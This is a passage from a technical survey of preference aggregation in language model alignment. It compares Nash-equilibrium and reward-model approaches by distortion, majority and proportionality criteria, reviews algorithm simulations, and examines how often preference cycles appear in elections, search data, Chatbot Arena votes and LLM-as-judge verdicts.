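κ, which is the same for everyone, measures how decisive users are. With κ = 5, a user who values one option at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time, while a user who sees a difference of 0.01 picks the better option only 51.2% of the time. In the example above, the mild majority now answers almost at random, so B wins 73.5% of duels and the equilibrium plays B.

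Comparisons still don't fully capture how strongly users prefer one option, because the probability of choosing it can't exceed one however much a user cares. Suppose 19% of users value a at 1 and b at 0, while 81% value b at 0.1 and a at 0. With κ = 5, b wins 50.5% of duels, so the equilibrium always plays b. This gives an average utility of 0.081, while always playing a would give 0.19, about 2.3 times as much.

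It can't get much worse than that. Consider one user who values two options at u and v. The user's expected score for the first against the second is at most

(κ/2) × u − s × v, where s = (1 − e^(−κ)) / (1 + e^(−κ)).

The number s is the expected score when the utilities differ by 1. If u is at least v, the expected score is at most κ(u − v)/2, because the curve is steepest at zero. If u is less than v, the expected score is at most −s(v − u), because the curve flattens out. Since s never exceeds κ/2, the bound holds in both cases.

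Now let w be the equilibrium strategy, k the option with the highest average utility, and U the average utility over all users. The equilibrium scores at least zero against k, so averaging the inequality gives

0 ≤ (κ/2) × U(w) − s × U(k), and therefore U(k)/U(w) ≤ κ/(2s).

For κ = 5 the limit is 2.53. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less if each user makes only one comparison. They construct a population in which a minority loves one option and the majority slightly prefers all the others. The group sizes are balanced so that every duel is even, which makes every entry in the preference matrix zero. With many options, a guess will almost certainly miss the valuable one. If each user makes several comparisons, a method might recognise the minority from patterns in individual answers, so the limit then applies only to methods that, like the equilibrium and the Borda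 winner, rarely choose an option that loses to all the others.

| κ | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the equilibrium | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large κ, Borda's distortion is at least about κ, which is twice the equilibrium's. This affects reward training without a penalty and leaderboards that fit a Bradley–Terry model, since both favour the Borda winner when the compared pairs are drawn independently.

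The difference can grow much larger when training has to keep the model close to a reference model. The equilibrium keeps the same bound, now relative to the best strategy within the allowed distance, but the distortion of reward training can grow exponentially with κ. In one example with κ = 10, one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and everything else at 0, and all the others value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Almost every comparison involves c, which nearly always wins, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.0245% against 0.0223%) because of the few users who value b. The score model therefore ranks b above a. If the reference model almost never produces c, and the trained model has to stay close to it, the choice is effectively between a and b. Reward training picks b, although a is worth 500 times as much on average. The equilibrium picks a, which wins 73% of direct comparisons with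 b.

This example depends on collecting comparisons of answers the model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward training can do when the compared answers come from the reference model. Their bound for the equilibrium also requires κ to be the same for everyone. Hesitation is a poor guide to how much people care if some decide easily about minor things while others hesitate over things that matter greatly to them.

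### What a majority can count on

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, defend the equilibrium because it respects majorities, which is a different standard from average utility. In their example, five people rank three colours in the same pattern as Brandt's five voters. Three rank blue first, red second and green last, and two rank red first, green second and blue last. The equilibrium choice is blue, but a model trained on fitted scores produces red, the Borda winner. Without green, the same training would produce blue, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

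Someone who prefers scores can reply that red is everybody's first or second choice. Suppose the three blue supporters value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, and the other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. Red then has an average utility of 0.94 and blue only 0.6. But if these people answer as hesitantly as Gölz and colleagues assume, with κ = 5, red also wins 62% of its duels with blue and becomes the equilibrium choice. The dispute is greatest when people answer decisively even between options they value almost equally.

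When there is no Condorcet winner, the majority guarantee applies to a group of options. The *Smith set* is the smallest nonempty group whose members each beat every option outside it. If A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D, the Smith set is A, B and C. A method is *Smith consistent* if it only plays options from this set.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the equilibrium is Smith consistent if there are no exact ties. Suppose an equilibrium strategy gave some weight to D. A challenger could drop D and keep the other options in the same proportions. It would break even against the strategy's mix of A, B and C, by skew-symmetry, and win against D, so it would beat the equilibrium, which is impossible. If the strategy played only D, any member of the Smith set would beat it.

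This argument does not depend on the exact size of the margins. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace each win probability with a function of it that is continuous at one half, to find which other payoffs would work. The resulting game is Smith consistent exactly when the payoffs are skew-symmetric, apart from a constant added to all of them, and an option that wins less than half of its duels with another gets a lower payoff than it would for a tie.

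Log-odds, for example, satisfy both conditions. A preference model that identifies every winner correctly also satisfies them, even if it gets every margin wrong, as long as swapping the two answers flips the sign of its output. A preference model that favours whichever answer comes first can lose the guarantee.

Smith consistency is a weak guarantee when the Smith set is large, and it rules out nothing when the set contains every option. An option in the Smith set may also get no weight in the equilibrium. In an example by Liu and colleagues, four options form a cycle and all belong to the Smith set, but the only equilibrium gives three of them equal probability and the fourth none. The fourth wins 44% of its duels against that mixture.

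### When the equilibrium mixes

Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the equilibrium plays a single option if there is a Condorcet winner and at least three otherwise. They see playing several options as a way to preserve minority preferences, so they ask how often a Condorcet winner exists.

With only three answers, cycles are fairly rare, occurring in about 6% of populations if the shares of the six possible rankings are random. For more answers, Liu and colleagues use the *Luce model*, in which every answer has a positive weight. Each person builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next answer with probability proportional to its weight. If all weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call *impartial culture*.

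Suppose at least three people rank K answers and the weights stay within fixed bounds. The probability of a cycle then approaches one exponentially fast as K grows. A Condorcet winner becomes rare more slowly. For m people, its probability is of order

K^(1 − m/l), where l is m/2 rounded up,

apart from logarithmic factors. This is 1/√K for three people and K^(−2/3) for five, or about 1% and 0.2% for 10,000 answers if we leave out constants.

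A rough count explains the rate for three people with equal weights. If an answer is in the top fraction x of all three rankings, then for any two of those rankings, about K × x² answers are above it in both. A Condorcet winner can't have any such answers above it, because two people are a majority and would prefer them, so x can be at most about 1/√K. The chance that a given answer is this high in all three rankings is about K^(−3/2), so the chance that one of the K answers qualifies is about 1/√K.

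The theorem is weaker evidence against score models than it looks. In the Luce model, a random person ranks answer i above answer j with probability λ(i)/(λ(i) + λ(j)), where λ is the weight. This is a Bradley–Terry model with scores ln λ. If the weights differ, the population as a whole has no cycles, and a score model describes its pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles arise because a few people rank a great many answers. With a fixed list of answers and enough people, the majority preferences would come to match the order of the weights. The theorem is relevant to a small panel of raters, but it doesn't show that a large population has cyclic preferences.

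The equilibrium also doesn't guarantee minorities a fair share. In the 51/49 split, it always picks the majority's choice, although almost half the users disagree. When it does mix, the weights can have little to do with the sizes of the groups, as in the population of search users with rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B.

| Group sizes (favourite A, B, C) | Equilibrium weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|
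| 40%, 35%, 25% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| 45%, 30%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |

In the first row, the smallest group gets its favourite more often than the second-largest group does. In the second row, five percent of users have moved from the group that likes B best to the group that likes A best. A's weight stays the same, and C's weight increases.

### Giving each group its share

One remedy is *preference matching*, which aims to reproduce the population's split. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with scores s, this means playing option i with probability proportional to e^(s(i)). With two options, a 51/49 split of preferences then gives a 51/49 split of answers.

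A score model can do this with a small change to the objective. The program maximises the expected score plus the entropy of its strategy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The best strategy then has exactly the required probabilities.

It is harder to design a game whose equilibrium matches the target. Any Smith-consistent game fails because Bradley–Terry preferences with distinct scores always have a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium plays only that option. Shi and colleagues also consider games in which an option's payoff against itself is a fixed constant and its payoff against another option is a fixed smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. They prove that no such game has the target as its only equilibrium for every possible target. A suitable game does exist if the payoffs can depend on the number of options, but a developer doesn't know how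 many answers a language model could give.

The theorem leaves out the KL penalty that most training methods add. With a uniform reference, two options and a penalty of strength β, the equilibrium weights A and B in the ratio e^(P(A,B)/β) to 1. At β = 0.5, a 51/49 split of preferences gives a 51/49 split of answers. The match is only approximate for larger margins. For example, a 90/10 split of preferences gives an 83/17 split of answers.

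*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims for weights proportional to the number of people who like each option best, instead of using the game. Pairwise data don't determine those numbers. Every duel among A, B and C is even if half the population ranks them A–B–C and the other half C–B–A, in which case nobody likes B best. Every duel is also even if half rank them B–A–C and half C–A–B, but then nobody likes A best.

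An option's lowest win rate is an upper limit on the share of people who like it best, because those people vote for it in every duel. The proposed method gives each option a weight proportional to that rate. In the 51/49 case, the weights are 51% and 49%. In the population of 40%, 35% and 25%, the lowest win rates of A, B and C equal the group sizes, so every group gets exactly its share.

This method doesn't always work so well, because with K options, no method that uses only pairwise preferences can guarantee every group more than a fraction 2/K of its share in all populations. Unlike the equilibrium, it can also give an option more total weight when someone adds an exact copy of that option. Adding a copy of A to the last example changes the lowest win rates to 40%, 40%, 35% and 25%, and raises the combined weight of the two copies from 40% to 57%.

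Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule. A method that always plays the Condorcet winner must give B nothing in the 51/49 case, so no method can satisfy both principles. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the equilibrium beat a film drawn uniformly at random 77% of the time but gave at least one group none of its share. The proportional method beat the random film 60% of the time and gave every group at least 49% of its share.

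### Different answers for different people

The conflict over shares arises only if everyone draws from the same mixture, but a chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, illustrate the benefit with two equally large groups, each of which values its favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. Any shared mixture has an average utility of 1/2. Giving each group its favourite raises the average to 1.

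If the groups don't overlap, the learner can find a separate equilibrium for each. But one user can be a teacher, a parent and a Spanish speaker. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm maintains one mixture per group, combines the mixtures of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. With enough data, no fixed mixture beats the resulting policy by much, on average, in any group. The distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues then holds for every group at once, whereas the ordinary equilibrium guarantees it only for the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is larger if some groups are small.

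The bound improves when the members of a group want similar things. Suppose the best single mixture for a group has an average utility of 0.85, and giving each member their favourite would raise this to 0.90. With κ = 5 and unlimited data, the group is guaranteed an average utility of at least 0.77, so its distortion is at most about 1.1 instead of 2.53. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under the ordinary equilibrium.

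All this depends on the learner being able to tell which groups a user belongs to, and on those groups being related to preferences. Brodkey and colleagues show that if the groups are unrelated to preferences, the earlier limit on distortion applies again. Personalisation also doesn't help when a single decision has to apply to everyone.

Offering a second answer can help serve users the learner knows nothing about. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) let one player, the Leader, choose an answer first. The Follower sees it and responds with the answer most likely to beat it. Without penalties, neither player needs to randomise. The Leader picks the option with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. With groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, that option is A, which loses to C 60% of the time. A therefore guarantees a win rate of only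 40%, compared with 50% for the equilibrium, but the Follower then offers C, and after that B, so every user sees their favourite within three answers.

Pásztor and colleagues compare using a Follower with drawing repeatedly from the equilibrium, for three groups of equal size. A user has a 67% chance of seeing their favourite within two answers with a Follower, compared with 56% for repeated draws. Within three answers, the chances are 100% and 70%. In this example the whole advantage comes from not repeating an answer, because drawing from the equilibrium without repeats also gives 67% and 100%. A trained Follower may still be useful for a language model, because the model can easily repeat an answer in different words. In a training run with a small model, the Follower's revision beat the answer it revised 60.5% of the time, according to the preference model.

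The Follower does not help the 49% who prefer B to A. The Leader offers A, and the Follower's best reply is also A, because A ties with itself while B would lose.

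## Simulations on games with known answers

In a simulation, the programmer chooses the payoff matrix and uses a random number generator to produce the judges' answers. The learner sees only these noisy results, but the programmer knows the matrix, so can compute the true duality gap in every round and compare it directly with a proved rate. A gap of C/tᵃ, plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, is a straight line with slope −a. The height of the line gives an estimate of C, which tends to be much smaller than the value in the proof.

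### Six algorithms in two security games

Hait and colleagues tested PMO-LB, their algorithm with a t^(−1/2) guarantee, on two *security games*, in which a defender patrols an area and attackers choose targets. A public generator built both games from a 7 by 7 grid map. The first has five attackers and a 61 by 21 payoff matrix, and the second has four attackers and a 39 by 35 matrix. Each run lasted 10 million rounds, and the plotted gaps are averages over ten runs.

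Five other algorithms played the same games, including two by Fiegel and colleagues and the mirror descent method from *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023). Hait and colleagues fitted slopes from round 10,000 onwards, and the last column shows how much the gap should shrink from that round to the last.

| Method | Sees both players' choices | Proved slope | Predicted reduction in the gap |
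|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | no | −1/8 | 2.4-fold |
| Playing the running average | no | −1/5 | 4-fold |
| Log-barrier | no | −1/4 | 5.6-fold |
| Uniform exploration | yes | −1/4 | 5.6-fold |
| Exploring in shared random rounds | no | −1/3 (in expectation) | 10-fold |
| PMO-LB | yes | −1/2 | 32-fold |

For most of the algorithms, the fitted slope agreed with the proved one. PMO-LB consistently did better than all the others.

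Uniform exploration is the fairest comparison for PMO-LB because it is the only other method that uses both players' choices. Ignoring constants, the proved bounds imply that PMO-LB overtakes it after about K⁶ rounds, or 3.5 billion for 39 options, but in the simulation PMO-LB was ahead within 10 million. The K² factor in PMO-LB's bound therefore looks too large, at least for these games.

The simulation probably didn't run PMO-LB as the theorem describes it. Hait and colleagues say they used the theory's settings where it prescribes them and tuned the rest for stable performance. The theory does prescribe γ, the strength of the penalty for giving an option very little weight. With 61 options and δ = 5%, its formula gives a γ of about 8 even at the end of the run. Because payoffs lie between −1 and 1, that penalty would keep every option's weight within about 1% of uniform, and the gap would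 hardly change. The plotted curves almost certainly come from a smaller γ, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Ten runs are also too few to check a high-probability guarantee. If 5% of runs went badly wrong, a batch of ten would contain no bad run about 60% of the time.

Neither game is a preference matrix, which has to be square because both players choose from the same list. The results are still relevant to dueling bandits, since PMO-LB gets the same kind of feedback in both settings, but they don't show whether skew-symmetry makes learning easier or harder.

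### A game where regret grows more slowly than √T

Ito and colleagues tested regret on a two-by-two game that they designed for the purpose. The table shows the row player's expected payoff.

| | Column option 1 | Column option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row option 1** | 0 | 3ε |
| **Row option 2** | 1 − ε | 2ε |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses option 2 with probability 3ε and the column player chooses option 1 with probability ε. When ε is small, each player chooses a single option almost every time. The regret bound for Tsallis-INF then has a term of order √(εT), which shrinks as ε does, and a term of order 1/ε, which grows. Ignoring logarithms, both terms are of order T^(1/3) when ε = T^(−1/3).

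Ito and colleagues ran the game 512 times for each T, with ε = T^(−1/3). They compared Tsallis-INF with UCB1 and with Exp3, whose regret is of order √T against any opponent. The theory predicts slopes of 1/3 for Tsallis-INF, 1/2 for Exp3 and 1 for UCB1. The slopes fitted to runs of at least 100,000 rounds were close to these values.

Each T on the plot belongs to a different game, with ε equal to 0.1 at 1,000 rounds and 0.01 at a million, so the slope of 1/3 doesn't describe how regret grows during a single run. If ε stays fixed, the bound goes back to growing like √T once T is much larger than 1/ε³. The test confirms that Tsallis-INF benefits when an equilibrium is nearly a single option, but it doesn't show that regret in any one game grows more slowly than √T in the long run.

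### A preference matrix with 256 options

The second simulation by Ito and colleagues does use a preference matrix, and option 1 is its Condorcet winner. Option 1 beats option 2 by a small margin m and each of the other 254 options by 0.2. Option 2 always beats those 254. Two copies of Tsallis-INF play against each other, and a run succeeds if both play option 1 more often than any other option.

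Ito and colleagues compare the number of rounds this takes with a benchmark from the work of Maiti and colleagues on identification,

N = 2 × (1/m² + 254/0.2²).

Each run lasted 128 × N rounds, and there were 512 runs for each value of m. For m = 0.01, N is 32,700, so each run lasted about 4.2 million rounds.

The two groups disagreed about what happens as m shrinks. A figure in the earlier work suggested that Tsallis-INF would need an ever larger multiple of N. In the analysis by Ito and colleagues, the multiple is instead proportional to

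(1 + 254r) / (1 + 254r²), where r = m/0.2.

This expression equals 1 when all the margins are the same. It rises to about 8.5 near r = 1/17 and falls back towards 1 as r approaches zero, so the multiple can't grow without limit.

In the simulation, the multiple changed direction at r = 1/20 among the values tested, close to the prediction. Ito and colleagues describe this point as a minimum, but their formula has a maximum there. If their description is right, the simulation contradicts the theory. More likely they wrote "minimum" but meant "maximum", since they present the result as support for an upper limit of about √256 = 16 times N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

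Fewer than N duels can be enough. Saad and colleagues showed that a learner can rule out an option by finding any other option that beats it. Here, dueling the 254 weak options against option 2 would rule them out very quickly.

Work in this field normally assumes a Condorcet winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues write that regret is commonly measured as the average shortfall from a single best option. A simulation that plots this measure can't show how an algorithm performs when the top options form a cycle.

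### Self-play on random matrices

Tests of self-play methods for language models, by contrast, use games that rarely have a Condorcet winner. Zhou and colleagues drew the win probabilities in half of each preference matrix uniformly between 0 and 1 and filled in the other half by symmetry. With ten options, each option has a 1/2⁹ probability of beating all nine others, so only about 2% of these matrices have a Condorcet winner, and practically none do with 100 options.

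Zhou and colleagues tried three strengths of the penalty for straying from the reference model, with β equal to 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 on the scale used here. The learner saw exact scores and could set the probability of each of the ten options separately. With the extragradient method, the gap in the regularised game fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as linear convergence requires. This happened even at β = 0.2, where the step size was about twice the largest their proof allows.

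Plain mirror descent did nearly as well when β was large. This fits the proof of last-iterate convergence by Liu and colleagues, which covers step sizes up to about 0.1 at β = 0.2, and the simulation used a step size of 0.05.

Nash-MD stopped short of the regularised equilibrium, and Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation of the leftover error in its theorem. But their simulation gave the reference model a 12.5% share of the opponent mixture, whereas the theorem uses a share of hβ, which would have been at most 1% here. A larger fixed share makes the method settle further from the equilibrium, so the error with the theorem's share may be much smaller than the plots suggest.

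The single-step version of these updates requires drawing pairs uniformly, but language model training can't draw pairs of answers this way. One baseline instead used mirror descent with pairs drawn from the current strategy. This scales each option's update by its current probability, so rare options change slowly. The baseline failed to converge linearly even with exact scores and only ten options.

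Noise made progress much slower. When Zhou and colleagues estimated each update from 100 samples at β = 0.02, they used a step 100 times smaller than with exact scores. At the rate in their theorem, halving the distance to the equilibrium takes about 350,000 rounds with the smaller step, instead of 3,500.

### Testing the original game without a penalty

All of these gaps are for the regularised game, whereas *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* measures the gap in the original game. It tests optimistic multiplicative weights, mostly on matrices built to have an equilibrium that gives every option positive probability, as the theorem requires. Each of these matrices is generated by picking a few strategies at random, then drawing a random matrix in which every option exactly ties with each of those strategies.

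The method converged linearly on every ten-option matrix. Methods with a penalty of β = 0.002 levelled off at a gap that depended on β. The theory also predicts this plateau. With ten options and a uniform reference, it bounds the gap of the regularised equilibrium at about 0.009.

Some of the matrices may have been completely random. A random preference matrix with an even number of options almost never has an equilibrium that uses all of them, so the new theorem wouldn't apply. The earlier proof by Wei and co-authors would still apply, because such a matrix normally has only one equilibrium.

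Three other methods failed to converge despite having convergence proofs, which is the clearest disagreement between theory and simulation in these tests. The proofs assume that each method exactly solves an optimisation problem in every round, but the simulation used only ten gradient steps per problem, too few to get close to the exact solution. Even with so few steps, these methods took three to ten times as long to run as the others.

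The successful method also ran outside its theorem, with a step size more than three times the largest one the proof covers. The straight lines therefore show that the method works well on these matrices, but they don't test the proved rate. The experimenters chose the step size by trying values from 0.0001 to 100 on 100 random matrices, keeping those that converged most often and then preferring the smallest final gap. Someone learning from real people couldn't tune an algorithm this way, because computing the final gap requires the matrix that the algorithm is supposed to be learning about.

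Optimistic multiplicative weights still did better than the other algorithms tested when there were 100 options and a small neural network, with layers ten units wide, replaced the table. However, the paper reports consistent linear convergence only for tables. The network's input was random noise, so the test couldn't show whether learning about one prompt helps with another.

### How simulated judges differ from people

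Simulated judges follow the basic model exactly, with independent duels and fixed probabilities. Real raters get tired and the mix of users shifts over time, but none of these tests included such changes. Many of the self-play tests had no noise.

The experimenters also constructed the matrices rather than estimating them from people's choices, so they decided how much the preferences would cycle. With three options, a randomly filled matrix has a cycle 25% of the time, while a random population of voters who each rank the options consistently produces one about 6% of the time.

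## Measurements of cycles in real preference data

An equilibrium needs a mixed strategy only when the top options form a cycle or tie exactly, so the practical value of mixed strategies depends on how often this happens in real preferences. The frequency is hard to measure because noise alone can produce cycles in the data.

Suppose three options are equally good and someone judges each pair once. The three results have eight equally likely combinations. In two of them, every option wins once and loses once, so noise alone produces a cycle in 25% of these experiments. Judging each pair a larger odd number of times doesn't lower this figure, because each majority is still a coin toss. Twenty equally good options form 1,140 triples, of which about 285 would look cyclic.

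False cycles also appear when the real differences between options are small. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%, a single duel per pair produces a false cycle with probability 24%. With 101 duels per pair, the probability is still about 4%.

### Telling cycles from noise

A preference matrix satisfies *weak stochastic transitivity* if, whenever a wins at least half its duels against b and b wins at least half against c, a also wins at least half against c. A cycle violates this condition. The usual tests assume the condition holds and check whether the data contradict it. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that passing such a test does not prove transitivity, since the sample may be too small to reveal a violation.

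Toyoda's own test assumes a violation unless the data rule it out. If the observed order is A, B, C, ruling it out requires clear evidence that A beats C and strong combined evidence from the other two pairs. When the better option wins 60% of the time in all three pairs, this takes a little over 100 duels per pair at a 5% error rate. The test also needs the same number of duels for every pair, which a public voting site doesn't provide.

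Some studies test *strong stochastic transitivity* instead, which also restricts the size of the margins. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%. Strong transitivity fails, but there is no cycle and A is the Condorcet winner. A paper can therefore report widespread "intransitivity" without having found any cycles.

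### One person's choices

Tiapkin and colleagues write that human judgments frequently violate transitivity, citing, among other works, a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky showed students five gambles. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, and the prize fell by 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last gambles and choose the last, which would make their preferences cyclic.

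Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern, and gave them every pair 20 times. Several of them made cyclic choices. Because of the screening, the experiment shows that cycles are possible, but not how common they are. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the choices with a more accurate test, and only one student's violation remained statistically significant.

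Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober proposed a different explanation in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person may always have a consistent ranking, but that ranking may change from moment to moment. The person's choices then look like those of a population of consistent voters, so the percentages choosing A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200. With five options, checking this limit for every triple fully tests the explanation. The researchers gave 18 people updated versions of Tversky's gambles, again 20 times per pair, and the explanation fitted nearly everyone's choices.

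A person's average choices can still form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time each, the percentages total only 180, so a person whose ranking changes over time could have made these choices. The preference matrix still contains a cycle, and its equilibrium is still a mixture. The 2011 study undermines only the claim that people contradict themselves at any given moment.

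### Elections and polls

In elections, cycles come from disagreement between people. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in surveys of voters after 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking, so each individual's preferences are consistent by construction.

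They found one election without a Condorcet winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. To check whether chance could explain it, they drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents, with replacement, and about 74% of these had no cycle. The cycle also disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Cycles among lower-ranked candidates were also very rare, and only 5 of the 8,099 triples of candidates across all the elections were cyclic.

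In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted Condorcet winners in actual ranked ballots, which have no survey error. The table lists their counts beside the survey results.

| Data | Elections or polls | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| National election surveys | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
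| Internet polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The low rates in real elections agree with an older summary of 37 studies, quoted by Brandl and colleagues, which concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

Close results are less likely to create cycles here than in the coin-toss calculation, because the same people judge every pair. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the party D66 led the VVD by 15 of 938 respondents, and the VVD led GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would create a cycle. The only strict ranking that helps to reverse both puts GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, and only 5% of respondents held it. Barbaro and Kurella calculate that a new sample would need about 16 extra people with this ranking. Voters also tend to see politics along a left–right scale, and few put the party in the middle last, which is usually enough to prevent a cycle.

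The internet polls are much smaller. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots for nine options, so ties and chance results are common. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* gives figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service. A Condorcet winner existed in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) makes it possible to separate ties from cycles. Its collection also treats sports results, such as Formula 1 races, as elections. One option beats all the others in 86% of the elections, and in another 8% the best option beats some and ties with the rest. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so there must be a cycle. Among rankings of cities, the share in which every option loses to another is 35%.

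Even a real cycle may hardly matter. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The equilibrium lottery gives Worlobah 72%, Arab 23% and Gordon 5%. Choosing Arab outright does almost as well, with a duality gap of about 0.003, because Arab loses only to Worlobah, by 15 votes.

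### Search rankers

Condorcet winners are missing most often in data from search engines. Dudík and colleagues used 136 rankers from a public Microsoft dataset to repeat a 2014 experiment by Zoghi and co-authors. They cite the earlier paper as showing that problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in practice. The 2014 experiment simulated an ideal user who examines every document, while Dudík and colleagues simulated someone looking for general information on a broad topic, which they consider more realistic.

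The share of sampled ranker sets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the sets grew larger. But the vast majority of equilibria still included only one or three rankers, and fewer than 0.03% included five.

A program generated the clicks, not people. Each ranker sorts documents by a single feature, which makes it cruder than the finished systems a company would compare. The cycles probably arise from averaging over queries, because a ranker that does well on one kind of query can do badly on another. If so, a system that picks a ranker to suit each query might not need a mixture.

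### Votes on language models

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models and found that one score per model doesn't fit the votes. Votes between closely related models are more lopsided than the scores imply. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B wins 64.7% of its duels with the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models imply 60.3%.

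This failure of the Bradley–Terry model can't create a cycle. Bakshi and colleagues correct it by multiplying the difference between two scores by a positive number that depends on how closely related the models are, so the model with the higher score is still the favourite in every duel.

They also tried a statistical method that allows cycles. It reduced the prediction error on new votes by at most about 0.02%, and it did worse than plain scores on pairs of models absent from its training data. This is evidence against large cycles throughout the data, but not against small ones, because correcting a forecast from 50% to 51% would reduce the error by about the same amount.

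The votes show a clear winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in an older set of Chatbot Arena votes, even though the full set of models couldn't be ranked in a single order. In newer votes, Khalaf and colleagues found that the equilibrium strategy is to always choose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People still disagreed a great deal in those newer votes. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two language groups drawn at random favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. Groups can disagree this often without producing a cycle at the top of the combined data.

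All these results average over many prompts, whereas language model training compares single answers to the same prompt. Chatbot Arena votes can't be used to measure cycles among single answers, because a typical vote compares only two answers to a prompt that nobody else judges. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does include a dataset of cycles among single answers, but it constructs them by switching criteria, for example comparing one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The dataset can be used to test whether a preference model can represent a cycle, but not to measure how often people produce one.

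### Language models as judges

Many developers use a language model in place of human raters, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes inconsistent cycles as a pervasive problem with such judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's verdicts were non-transitive on AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs. The table shows the results.

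| Judge | Three models of clearly different quality | Three models of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.4% | 20.9% |

The weaker judge's rate is close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. Xu and colleagues suspect that this judge couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones and that its choices mostly reflected its biases.

For example, a judge that always prefers the first answer produces a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A, whatever the answers contain. Xu and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They also tried six prompt templates for the judge, which brought only limited improvement according to *ELSPR* (2025).

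Averaging over instructions helped far more. When Xu and colleagues combined GPT-4-Turbo's judgments on all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. A few cycles appeared when the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order.

Stronger judges tend to produce fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for one set of GPT-4o verdicts and more intransitivity with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But asking a judge to reason step by step made its pairwise verdicts more accurate and less transitive, so the number of cycles is an imperfect measure of judge quality.

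Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise could explain such patterns. They asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. Violations of strong transitivity were larger than noise around a single ranking would produce, even within one wording and one order. Some violations were true cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

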